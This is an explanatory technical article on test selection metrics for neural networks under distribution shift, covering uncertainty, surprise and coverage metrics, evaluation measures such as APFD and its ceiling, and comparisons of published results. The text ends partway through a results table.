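# Test selection metrics for deep learning under distribution shift: which hold up, and why

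## What is test selection, and how is a selection metric judged?

Test selection means choosing which few inputs from a large unlabelled collection people will label to test a neural network. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers have for decades reordered test cases to find failures early. Test selection is useful because collecting inputs is usually much easier than labelling them. Manual labelling is hard to avoid because, as Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, nobody would need the network if a program could supply the right answers automatically. Hu (2023) reports in *Label-Efficient Deep Learning Engineering* that experienced developers needed more than 600 hours to label the code of only four software libraries, and that labelling the first version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took groups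 of people more than three years.

Suppose a team has trained a classifier, a network that sorts images into ten classes, and has since collected 10,000 new images without labels, called the test pool. It has money to label 100 of them, which is its labelling budget. Test selection is the problem of choosing which 100 to label.

It could draw them at random, and random selection is the baseline that any cleverer method has to beat. A cleverer method needs information that exists before anyone has labelled anything, and the most obvious source is the network's own output. For an input $x$, a classifier with $C$ classes computes a vector of probabilities $p = [p^1, \dots, p^C]$ that add up to 1, and its prediction is the class with the highest one. In Hu's illustration a picture yields 0.90 for dog, 0.05 for cat and 0.05 for tiger. An output of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would lead to the same prediction,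 dog, by a much thinner margin. (Nothing guarantees that predictions made at 0.90 are right nine times in ten.)

A selection metric is a rule for choosing test inputs. Uncertainty metrics rank inputs higher when the model's output is less certain. Surprise metrics compare the network's activations on an input with those produced by the training data, and diversity metrics select inputs that differ from one another.

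*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metrics that rank the whole pool from those that pick a subset. If the pool holds 10,000 images, a ranking orders all of them, and the team labels from the top until its budget runs out, so one ranking serves any budget. A subset method returns, say, 100 images and leaves the other 9,900 unordered. Any ranking can therefore be used to select a subset, but a subset method can't be used to rank the pool. Li and colleagues had to exclude two subset methods, MCP and DATIS, from their ranking experiments, and could include DATIS only after removing its second stage, which discards redundant inputs. A team might still want a subset method with such a stage, because the top 100 images in a ranking may all be near-copies of the same difficult image.

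### Three purposes

Which 100 images to select depends on what the team wants from the labels. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines three purposes. In the definitions, $T$ is the pool, $S$ is the set of selected inputs, $b$ is the budget and $acc(S)$ is the network's accuracy on $S$. In all three, $S$ must contain exactly $b$ inputs.

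- To find mispredictions, choose the $S$ that makes $acc(S)$ as low as possible.
- To estimate accuracy on the pool, choose the $S$ that makes $|acc(S) - acc(T)|$ as small as possible.
- To guide retraining, choose the $S$ that, once labelled and used for further training, makes the new network's accuracy on the rest of the pool as high as possible.

Nobody can compute any of these quantities without labels, so every selection metric is a guess at the answer from indirect evidence.

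The purposes also conflict. Suppose the network is right on 90% of the pool. A metric that finds 60 mispredictions among its 100 picks is very good at finding errors, since random selection would find about 10. But the accuracy on those 100 images is 40%, so a team that used it as an estimate of accuracy on the pool would be off by 50 percentage points. A sample with exactly 10 mispredictions would give a perfect estimate but be no better than chance for finding errors. These numbers don't show how useful either sample would be for retraining.

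Researchers have mostly tested each metric for only one purpose. Zhang and colleagues compare 15 selection methods, including random selection, and report that earlier work had studied nine of them for one purpose, five for two, and none for all three.

### When the pool differs from the training data

A network usually performs best on data similar to its training data. Distribution shift means that later data follow a different distribution, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two forms of it by which probabilities change. Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its true label, with the subscripts $id$ and $ood$ for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

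Under covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays fixed:

$$P_{id}(x) \neq P_{ood}(x), \qquad P_{id}(y|x) = P_{ood}(y|x)$$

A blurred 7 is still a 7, but blurred digits have become more common. Under label shift the classes become more or less frequent, while the inputs within each class look the same as before:

$$P_{id}(y) \neq P_{ood}(y), \qquad P_{id}(x|y) = P_{ood}(x|y)$$

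Zhang and colleagues test five types of shift. They class the first four below as covariate shift.

- Corrupted: noise, blur or bad weather degrades the input. For a steering network they applied 15 such degradations to road images.
- Adversarial: an attacker computes small changes that push the network towards a wrong answer, although a person would still give the original label.
- Natural: the inputs come from a different real source and nobody has tampered with them. Byun and colleagues trained four networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested them on EMNIST, an extension of it. Their best network dropped from 99.16% accuracy on held-out MNIST digits to 95.74%, and their weakest from 97.74% to 72.90%.
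- Temporal: time has passed. A malware detector built on Android apps from 2017 faces apps from 2018 and 2019.
- Label: the mix of classes changes. From a set of film reviews they drew a pool with 80% positive and 20% negative ones.

Hu uses a coarser division, between synthetic shift, which a program creates by perturbing existing data, and natural shift, which arises when a camera moves to a new place or a product gets new customers. By either scheme, the older evidence covers some kinds of shift much more than others. Of the 26 papers on test selection that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 23 used original test data, 11 used adversarial inputs and 8 used corrupted ones. Two looked at natural shift and none at label shift.

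Studies rarely agree on how much of the pool to shift. Zhang and colleagues build every shifted pool from half original and half shifted inputs, and Li and colleagues do the same for their adversarial pools. Hu notes that MCP was evaluated on 80% original and 20% new data, while DeepGini, a well-known uncertainty metric, was evaluated on selections from new data only. He therefore ran his experiments on eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% shifted inputs in steps of ten percentage points.

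A half-and-half pool is a reasonable model of a system that still meets familiar inputs after deployment, but a metric can sometimes score well on it just by detecting the shifted images. LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, is right on 98.68% of the original MNIST test images and on 50.06% of the pool from Zhang and colleagues in which half the images are adversarial. If it does as well on the original half as on the full original set, it must be right on only about 1.4% of the adversarial half, which then contains nearly 99% of its errors. A metric that only recognised adversarial images would therefore appear to be excellent at finding errors. On the pool with corrupted images, the network is right 92.07% of the time, which implies about 85% on the corrupted half, so a metric that only recognised corruption would mostly pick images that the network classifies correctly.

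### Measures for a fixed budget

The simplest evaluation measure is the misprediction count, the number of selected inputs on which the prediction differs from the label:

$$\#Mis = |\{x \in S : \hat{y}(x) \neq y(x)\}|$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class and $y(x)$ the true one. For a network that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, evaluators must decide how large an error counts as wrong. Zhang and colleagues average the count over eleven thresholds, from 0 to 25 degrees, to avoid relying on a single arbitrary one. They also average over four budgets (50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs), so a metric that selects only mispredictions would score 125 in their tables. Forty mispredictions may all have the same underlying fault, so some studies group similar mispredictions into clusters and treat each cluster as one fault.

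Counts also depend on how many errors there are to find. Twenty-four mispredictions from 100 labels is a poor result if the pool contains thousands and a very good one if it contains 30. Test relative coverage (TRC), which Li and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper on a method named TestRank, divides by the most that the budget could have found:

$$TRC = \frac{|F_S|}{\min(|S|, |F|)}$$

where $F_S$ is the set of mispredictions in the selection and $F$ the set of mispredictions in the whole pool. With 30 errors in the pool and a budget of 100, finding 24 gives 24/30 = 0.80. With 1,000 errors in the pool, the same 24 give 24/100 = 0.24.

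A perfect selection always has a TRC of 1, but the expected TRC of random selection depends on the pool and the budget. While the budget is smaller than the number of errors, it equals the pool's error rate, so it is 0.10 if the network is wrong on a tenth of the pool and 0.50 if it is wrong on half. With a larger budget, it equals the share of the pool that the budget covers. Any metric's TRC approaches 1 as the budget approaches the size of the pool. A TRC of 0.55 can therefore be much better than random on an easy pool but barely better on one with half adversarial inputs.

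For estimating accuracy the usual measure is the absolute error,

$$AE = |\widehat{acc} - acc|$$

where $\widehat{acc}$ is the accuracy on the selected inputs and $acc$ the accuracy on the whole pool, both in per cent. Researchers can compute it because their pools come from benchmarks that already have labels; a tester in the field never learns the value. As a rough yardstick, the estimate from 100 random inputs has a standard error of 3 percentage points when the true accuracy is 90%.

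For retraining, the measure is the accuracy gain, the difference between the retrained and the original network on inputs that played no part in the retraining:

$$\Delta acc = acc_{new}(T \setminus S) - acc_{old}(T \setminus S)$$

This formula leaves two choices open. The first is whether to retrain the network on the selected inputs alone or together with the original training data, and past studies have done both. The second is whether to evaluate it on the rest of the pool, as Zhang and colleagues do, or on a separate test set with the same mixture of original and shifted data, as Hu does. The rest of the pool differs slightly from metric to metric. If a metric selects 100 inputs, all of them errors, from a pool of 10,000 inputs with 1,000 errors, the old network's accuracy on the remaining inputs is 90.9% rather than 90%, which leaves slightly less room for improvement. This bias is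 minor for pools of that size at budgets of 200 or fewer, but a separate test set avoids it.

### APFD and its ceiling

Rankings call for a measure that does not depend on one budget. The standard one is the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which researchers took over from software testing. For a pool of $N$ inputs with $M$ mispredictions,

$$APFD = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + TF_2 + \dots + TF_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

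where $TF_i$ is the position of the $i$-th misprediction in the ranking. The fraction is the average position of the mispredictions, as a share of the length of the ranking. If they sit on average a fifth of the way down, APFD is about 0.80. In its original use, which *Neural Network Embeddings for Test Case Prioritization* (2020) sets out, $TF_i$ is the position of the first test that reveals the $i$-th fault, and further tests that fail for the same reason do not count. Studies of neural networks generally do not know the faults, so they enter every misprediction separately. The word "fault" in the name is misleading here.

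APFD scores the whole ranking, including inputs that no one will label. *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (2021), a literature review, raises this objection for conventional software. Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 1,000 mispredictions and is ranked in two ways. The first ranking has 100 mispredictions in the top 100 places and the other 900 scattered at random below. The second has 100 correct predictions at the top, followed by all 1,000 mispredictions. The first has an APFD of about 0.55 and the second about 0.94, but a team that can label only 100 inputs would find 100 errors with the first and none with the second.

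Normalised APFD, a variant software testers use for limited budgets, also accounts for the share of all detectable failures that the executed tests detected; *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration* (2018) gives the formula. According to the literature review, APFD can change sharply when there are few faults. With five mispredictions in a pool, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers APFD by about 0.2.

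The more serious difficulty for work on distribution shift is that a perfect ranking does not reach an APFD of 1. A perfect ranking puts the $M$ mispredictions in places 1 to $M$, and those positions add up to $M(M+1)/2$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$APFD_{max} = 1 - \frac{M(M+1)}{2NM} + \frac{1}{2N} = 1 - \frac{M+1}{2N} + \frac{1}{2N} = 1 - \frac{M}{2N}$$

The highest possible APFD is 1 minus half the error rate. By the same steps, the worst possible ranking, with every misprediction at the end, has an APFD of $M/(2N)$. The range of possible APFD values therefore narrows as the error rate rises. In a random order, the average position is $(N+1)/2$, so the expected APFD is exactly 0.5 for any error rate.

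| Error rate of the pool | Worst ranking | Random order | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 88% | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The 50% row matches the half-adversarial MNIST pool almost exactly; the 88% row is hypothetical. At an error rate of 10%, an APFD of 0.74 represents a little over half of the possible improvement over random order (0.24 out of 0.45). At 50% it is nearly perfect, and at 88% it is impossible. APFD values from pools with different error rates therefore cannot be compared directly, but metrics can still be compared fairly on the same pool.

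This matters even for unshifted data. Li and colleagues report an APFD of 0.887 for DeepGini on SVHN, a set of house-number images on which their network is 95.37% accurate, and 0.869 on ImageNet-100, where the network is 88.78% accurate. Although its APFD is higher on SVHN, DeepGini achieves a smaller share of the possible improvement over random order there (81%) than on ImageNet-100 (83%).

On shifted pools the gap can be much larger. Li and colleagues observe that methods typically reach higher APFD on clean than on shifted data, and they attribute this to the model having more trouble capturing the patterns in shifted inputs. That may well be true, but the ceiling would lower the scores even if every metric ranked as well as before. On their corrupted version of Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), all the methods they tried score between 0.455 and 0.589. The error rate there can be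 at most 82%, because a higher rate would put the ceiling below 0.589. A reader needs the actual error rate to judge whether 0.55 on that pool is a weak ranking or a decent one. Only values near 0.5 are easy to interpret, because they mean chance-level ranking on any pool.

Byun and colleagues removed the ceiling in 2019 by plotting the number of errors found against the number of inputs examined, then dividing the area under this curve by the area for a perfect ranking. In their example, with 20 inputs and 5 errors, the areas are 83 and 90, so the score is 0.92, while the plain APFD of the same ranking is about 0.81. A perfect ranking always scores 1 under this measure, but in a large pool of $N$ inputs with $M$ errors, random order scores about $1/(2 - M/N)$ instead of 0.5. When half the predictions are wrong, that is 0.67.

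Their results on the four digit networks suggest that the ceiling is only part of the explanation. Ranking by the entropy of the output probabilities scored 0.948 for the network with 95.74% accuracy on EMNIST and 0.879 for the one with 72.90%. Random order would have scored about 0.51 and 0.58. The entropy ranking therefore achieved 89% of the possible improvement over random order for the first network but only 71% for the second, so the weaker network's errors were harder to rank. The four networks also differ in architecture, so it is unclear how much of this drop is due to the shift itself.

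## How do uncertainty and surprise metrics score an input?

Entropy, used for the ranking in Byun and colleagues' digit experiments, is one of four common ways to turn a classifier's output into an uncertainty score. The others are maximum probability, margin and DeepGini. All four use only the probabilities the network already computes, so they add almost no computation beyond running it once on every input in the pool. Surprise metrics also need the network's internal activations and its training data.

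### Four scores from the same output

Let $K$ be the number of classes, and let $p_1 \geq p_2 \geq \dots \geq p_K$ be the probabilities for one input, sorted from the highest down. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, a replication of earlier selection experiments on language models that classify program code, use these definitions:

$$\text{maximum probability} = p_1 \qquad \text{margin} = p_1 - p_2$$

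$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i \qquad \text{DeepGini} = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^2$$

A tester labels the most uncertain inputs first. Depending on the metric, these are the inputs with the lowest maximum probability or margin, or the highest entropy or DeepGini score.

Maximum probability is the network's estimate of the chance that its prediction is right. The margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities, measures how small a change would flip the prediction. For an output of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the margin is 0.05, so moving slightly more than 0.025 from the top class to the runner-up would flip the prediction. Entropy takes all the classes into account. It is 0 when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

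*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reduces measuring the chance of a misclassification to measuring the impurity of a set, meaning how mixed its contents are. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, represented by a bag of 60 red, 20 blue and 20 green balls. If you draw a ball, put it back and draw again, the two colours match with probability 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. The DeepGini score is the probability that they differ, 0.56. If all the balls were the same colour, the score would be 0.

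The four scores can disagree about which of two inputs is more uncertain:

| Output | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Maximum probability and margin rank the tied output (0.5, 0.5, 0) as more uncertain than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Entropy and DeepGini reverse that order because the second output spreads probability over three classes instead of two.

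If the aim is to find mispredictions and the network is calibrated, maximum probability ranks inputs correctly. The prediction is then wrong with probability $1 - p_1$, which is 0.5 for the tied output and 0.4 for the other, so labelling the inputs with the lowest $p_1$ maximises the expected number of mispredictions found. DeepGini is the error rate the network would have if it picked its answer at random in proportion to its probabilities. Real classifiers always pick the top class, so DeepGini equals or overstates the risk (since $\sum p_i^2 \leq p_1$), by an amount that varies between inputs.

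Scores that agree in the table can still rank other inputs differently. Margin ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0) as more uncertain than (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), while maximum probability gives the opposite order. With four classes, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a higher entropy than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) but a lower DeepGini score, because entropy gives more weight to small probabilities. In practice these differences seem to matter little. Weiss and Tonella (2022) found in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* that maximum probability and entropy perform as well as DeepGini.

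All of this assumes that the probabilities add up to 1. Some of the code classifiers that Asgari and colleagues tested can attach several labels to one input, each with its own probability. Without rescaling, an input with two labels at 0.9 each would have a DeepGini score of -0.62, lower than the score of 0 for a completely certain single-class prediction.

### Two classes, one ranking

With two classes there is only one free number. If the predicted class has probability $p$, the other has $1 - p$, and the scores become

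$$p, \qquad 2p - 1, \qquad -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p), \qquad 2p(1-p).$$

In a two-class task, the larger class probability $p$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Over this range, maximum probability and margin increase with $p$, while entropy and DeepGini decrease. All four metrics therefore rank inputs from most to least uncertain in the same order, so a study that compares them on a two-class task will find no difference between their rankings.

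The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues provides a check on this. DeepGini and entropy found identical numbers of mispredictions on its pools of film reviews, which the networks classify as positive or negative. The study's malware detectors also choose between two classes, but the two metrics' counts differ on three of the seven malware pools, by at most 1.5 mispredictions. Ties between inputs or rounding errors could explain gaps this small.

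### The limit on a calibrated model

The largest of $K$ numbers that add up to 1 can't be smaller than their average, so the predicted class always has a probability of at least $1/K$. On a calibrated model this is also the chance that the prediction is right. Hence

$$P(\text{misprediction}) = 1 - p_1 \leq 1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

The limit is 0.9 for ten classes, where it hardly matters, but 0.5 for two. With two classes, even the most uncertain input has only an even chance of being mispredicted, so a tester who labels 100 inputs chosen by uncertainty should expect to find at most 50 mispredictions, however many the pool contains. The results on film reviews are close to this limit. DeepGini and entropy found between 59.75 and 68.5 mispredictions on average out of a possible 125, or roughly half of the reviews they selected.

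An uncalibrated model can exceed the limit. Suppose a two-class network is wrong on 70% of the inputs where it gives its prediction a probability of about 0.5. Its developers could improve it just by reversing those predictions, so exceeding the limit is a sign of a systematic error in the model or the measurement.

The limit also applies only to selection by output probabilities. Calibration describes averages, so a calibrated model mispredicts one in ten of all the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 0.9. A metric that uses other information, such as activations, could in principle identify those mispredicted inputs. Most of its selections would then be errors, even on a perfectly calibrated two-class model.

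### Uncertainty from several predictions

A network that predicts a steering angle outputs a single number without probabilities, so none of the four scores applies to it. One alternative is to obtain several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ.

Monte Carlo dropout does this with a single trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers normally disable it after training so that the same input always gives the same output. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run each input $T$ times, with different neurons switched off each time. Byun and colleagues tried both 10 and 100 runs. They cite a proof by Gal and Ghahramani that a network with dropout before every layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty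 to each of its predictions.

For a classifier, the tester averages the $T$ probability vectors and takes the entropy of the average. Two runs that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) average to (0.5, 0.5), which has the highest possible entropy for two classes, even though each run gives one class a probability of 0.9. Two runs that both give (0.5, 0.5) have the same average, so this score can't separate disagreement between runs from uncertainty within each run. Byun and colleagues do not try to distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the input.

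For regression the score is the variance of the $T$ outputs $f_1, \dots, f_T$:

$$Var \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t^2 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\right)^2$$

Suppose four runs on one road image give steering angles of 4, 5, 5 and 6 degrees, and four runs on another give -6, 2, 9 and 15. The average is 5 degrees both times, but the variance is 0.5 for the first image and 61.5 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

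An ensemble works the same way, but its predictions come from several networks trained separately, typically from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where the training data strongly constrains the answer and to differ elsewhere. Training an ensemble of ten takes ten times as much compute as training one network, while Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training if the network already has dropout layers. Both methods multiply the compute needed for prediction by the number of runs or networks.

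### Activation traces and likelihood-based surprise

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, 2018) introduced surprise metrics, and *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) extended them. They are based on the assumption that a network is more likely to fail on an input that it processes differently from any training input.

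To measure the difference, the tester chooses a set of neurons, usually one layer. Their activation values on an input $x$ form a vector $\alpha(x)$, called the activation trace. The tester records the traces of all training inputs once, then compares the trace of each new input with them. In a classifier, the comparison is usually limited to training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as the new one, because an image may resemble many training images and still be unusual for its class. The method uses the predicted class, so it needs no labels from the pool.

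Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how rare a trace is. It uses kernel density estimation, which amounts to placing a small smooth bump on every training trace and averaging the heights of all the bumps at the position of the new trace:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x_i \in T_c} K_H\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad LSA(x) = -\log \hat{f}(x)$$

$T_c$ is the set of training inputs with predicted class $c$, $K_H$ is the bump (a Gaussian curve), and $H$ sets its width. $\hat{f}$ is high and LSA is low where training traces are dense. A density of 0.1 gives an LSA of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. Density estimation is slow when traces are long, so Kim and colleagues discard neurons whose activations barely vary over the training data.

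LSA values have no common scale, so they can only rank inputs within a single network. Kim and colleagues, for example, used a range of -180 to 2,000 to cover the values they expected from their MNIST classifier, and -70 to 0 for one of their steering networks.

### Distance-based surprise and its two versions

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) skips the density and works with distances between traces. Its computation, as Kim and colleagues define it, has four steps:

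1. Run the network on the new input $x$ and note the predicted class.
2. Among training inputs with that predicted class, find the one whose trace is nearest to that of $x$. Call it $x_a$ and the distance $dist_a$.
3. Among training inputs with any other predicted class, find the one whose trace is nearest to that of $x_a$. Call this distance $dist_b$.
4. Divide: $DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b$.

The search in step 3 starts from the neighbour $x_a$, not from the new input. Byun and colleagues restate the definition this way, as do Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*. The formula of Asgari and colleagues instead measures the second distance from the new input to the nearest training input of another class. This difference can reverse a ranking.

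In a small example, each trace covers two neurons, and the training set contains only a cat with trace (0, 0) and a dog with trace (10, 0). The network predicts "cat" for three new inputs.

| Trace of the new input | Distance to the cat | DSA, second distance from the neighbour | DSA, second distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), halfway to the dog | 5 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| (0, 6), off to the side | 6 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/11.7 = 0.51 |
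| (0, 100), far from everything | 100 | 100/10 = 10.00 | 100/100.5 = 0.995 |

The original definition gives by far the highest score to the input far from everything and the lowest to the one halfway to the dog. The version that starts from the input gives the halfway one the highest score. The original score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data in any direction, while the other levels off near 1 and responds mainly to how close the input is to another class. The two versions can therefore rank inputs differently on shifted data, where many inputs may be unlike any training example.

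The choice between the two versions hardly matters for unsurprising inputs. The distances from $x$ and from $x_a$ to the nearest trace of another class differ by at most $dist_a$. If the original DSA is 0.1, the other version must lie between about 0.09 and 0.11. If the original is 1, the other can be anything from 0.5 upwards. The two versions therefore diverge most for highly surprising inputs, which are the ones a tester would label. Zhang and colleagues report that they closely followed the original papers and used publicly available code, so their DSA results and those of Asgari and colleagues may not be for quite the same metric.

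Both definitions of DSA require classes. A steering network has no "other class" to measure against, and a large distance to the nearest trace would not mean much by itself, since the input may still lie in a crowded region.

### The Mahalanobis version

The third variant, MDSA, replaces the individual training traces with a summary: their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of the new trace from the mean:

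$$MDSA(x) = \sqrt{(\alpha(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\alpha(x) - \mu)}$$

This is a distance in units of normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons both have a mean of 10, with standard deviations of 2 and 5. A trace 4 above the mean on the first neuron scores 4/2 = 2, and a trace 4 above the mean on the second scores 4/5 = 0.8, although both are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. Asgari and colleagues leave out the square root, which doesn't change how inputs rank.

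MDSA works for regression as well as classification, and once $\mu$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$ are available, the computation needed to score an input does not depend on the number of training examples. However, MDSA assumes that the traces of a class form one roughly elliptical cloud. If the training data contain two separate kinds of cat, the mean lies between them, and an input that resembles neither can get a low score.

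All three variants depend on the choice of layer, and there is no reliable rule for choosing one. Kim and colleagues tested every layer of their image classifiers by how well surprise separated adversarial images from ordinary ones. The deepest hidden layer, the usual choice, was the best in only 17 of 57 cases. On that layer of the MNIST network, images from Carlini and Wagner's attack were on average less surprising by LSA than the original test images. Weiss and colleagues add that surprise scores can be highly sensitive to randomness in training, so two networks with the same design and training data may give noticeably different results. Maximum probability also depends on the trained network, but it doesn't require choosing a layer.

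### Highest surprise or a range of surprise

The simplest way to select inputs with surprise scores is to rank the pool by raw score and label the highest-scoring inputs first, as Zhang and colleagues do with LSA and DSA. In the original proposal, Kim argued instead that a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising", because an extremely surprising one may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign in a test of an animal classifier.

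Surprise coverage puts this into practice. The tester sets a lower and an upper bound, divides the range between them into $n$ equal buckets, and counts how many contain at least one selected input:

$$SC(S) = \frac{\text{number of buckets that contain the score of some } x \in S}{n}$$

Suppose five images have DSA values of 0.15, 0.18, 0.95, 1.70 and 1.75, four buckets divide the range from 0 to 2, and we can select three images. Ranking by raw score selects 1.75, 1.70 and 0.95, which fill two buckets. Selecting for coverage takes one image from each occupied bucket, for example 0.15, 0.95 and 1.70, and fills three.

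The set chosen for coverage thus includes an image with very low surprise, which the network probably classifies correctly. Labeling that image does little to help find mispredictions. Coverage makes more sense for a test set meant to show how the network behaves on the full range of inputs, from routine to strange. A poor result for surprise coverage is therefore not evidence against ranking by raw surprise, or vice versa.

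Surprise coverage also requires an upper bound and a number of buckets, which a raw ranking does not need. Inputs with surprise above the bound add no coverage, and Kim and colleagues chose the bounds by hand for each network. Each input can fall into only one of their 1,000 buckets, so a selection of 100 inputs could cover at most 10% of them.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is older than surprise and takes its inspiration from code coverage, the share of a program's statements that a set of tests executes. For a set of inputs $S$ and a network with neurons $N$, it is the share of neurons that at least one input activates above a threshold $t$:

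$$NC(S) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \alpha_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in S\}|}{|N|}$$

k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) is a finer version of neuron coverage. It divides the range of activation values each neuron showed on the training data into $k$ sections, then measures the share of sections, across all neurons, that the selected inputs reach.

Neuron coverage and KMNC both describe sets of inputs, and Zhang and colleagues class them as diversity metrics. KMNC is nearly useless for scoring a single input. One input gives each neuron one value, which falls in one of that neuron's $k$ sections, so coverage is always $1/k$ unless some value falls outside the training range. The tester therefore has to build the selection one input at a time, adding inputs that reach sections not yet covered. Plain neuron coverage soon stops rising as inputs are added. When Kim and colleagues added successive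 batches of adversarial images to a test set, it often stayed flat while surprise coverage kept rising.

More fundamentally, it isn't clear why activating one more neuron should matter. An unexecuted line of code may contain a bug that the existing tests couldn't have revealed, but nobody knows what most individual neurons do, so an inactive one doesn't indicate any particular untested behaviour.

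### What each metric needs and how long it takes

A team testing someone else's model may see only its output probabilities, so it can't compute surprise or neuron coverage. LSA, DSA and KMNC also require the training data, or at least a record of the model's activations on it. Zhang and colleagues timed how long each metric took to select 200 inputs. The last column of the table gives the average time per selection across their 22 classification settings, calculated from their totals.

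| Metric | Needs from the network | Needs training data | Works for regression | Seconds per selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | nothing | no | yes | 0.01 |
| Neuron coverage | activations | no | yes | 5 |
| DeepGini | probabilities | no | no | 7 |
| Entropy | probabilities | no | no | 7 |
| LSA | activations | yes | yes | 40 |
| DSA | activations, predicted class | yes | no | 81 |
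| KMNC | activations | yes | yes | 594 |

The study also includes two metrics that don't use the tested network, geometric diversity and standard deviation. Both measure how widely the selected inputs spread in the feature space of a separate, pre-trained network. They took about 11 and 10 seconds, respectively.

DSA takes 81 seconds, more than eleven times as long as DeepGini, but labelling 200 inputs at ten seconds each would take a person over half an hour. For pools like these, running time is a weak reason to prefer one metric to another, except perhaps for KMNC, whose step-by-step search took almost ten minutes on average and about 23 minutes per selection on the malware data.

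DSA slows down on large training sets because it compares every input in the pool with the stored training traces, so its running time grows with the number of inputs multiplied by the number of traces. MNIST has 60,000 training images and ImageNet has about 1.28 million, so each new input needs about 21 times as many comparisons on ImageNet, usually between longer traces. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original code to do the same computation in up to 97% less time, so measured times for DSA depend on the implementation as well as the method. Kim and colleagues found that surprise scores based on a random tenth of the training data correlated very closely with the full scores and took about a fifth of the time.

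## Which metrics find the most mispredictions on shifted data, and why do studies disagree?

In the older studies, uncertainty metrics are better than surprise metrics at finding mispredictions, with or without distribution shift. Two large comparisons from 2026 disagree about the surprise metric DSA. Zhang and colleagues report that it finds far more mispredictions than DeepGini, while Li and colleagues report that it orders inputs about as well as random shuffling. Differences in how the two teams used the scores and measured success account for much of the conflict, but one result on film reviews remains hard to explain.

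### Older results

*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly each metric correlates with misclassification on two image tasks, using networks that were more than 90% accurate. Uncertainty metrics had a correlation of about 0.4 on real images and about 0.6 on a mix of real and adversarial images, and clearly outperformed LSA and DSA. The plain output probability, which earlier work had overlooked, was among the best metrics. A later version of the paper, which used three image datasets, rated uncertainty metrics three times as strong as surprise metrics at identifying misclassified inputs.

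In a much larger test in 2022, Weiss and Tonella compared DeepGini with 38 other metrics on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and IMDb film reviews. They trained each network 100 times because surprise scores can change from one training run to the next. Their shifted pools contained equal numbers of original and corrupted inputs.

They found no significant differences between DeepGini, maximum probability and entropy. On the film reviews, these metrics and margin have the same reported APFD values, as expected, because they all rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes. Monte Carlo dropout with 200 runs did slightly better than all of them on corrupted MNIST (0.906 against 0.878 for DeepGini) but much worse on the original film reviews (0.604 against 0.735).

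DSA, ranked by raw score, was the best surprise metric but trailed DeepGini on all eight pools. To account for the APFD ceiling, the last two columns below give the share of the possible improvement over random order, calculated from the error rates that Weiss and Tonella list for their retraining experiments.

| Pool | DeepGini, APFD | DSA, APFD | DeepGini, share | DSA, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
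| MNIST, original | 0.982 | 0.925 | 97% | 86% |
| MNIST, half corrupted | 0.878 | 0.697 | 81% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, original | 0.864 | 0.767 | 81% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, half corrupted | 0.724 | 0.715 | 62% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.709 | 0.612 | 60% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, half corrupted | 0.689 | 0.579 | 58% | 24% |
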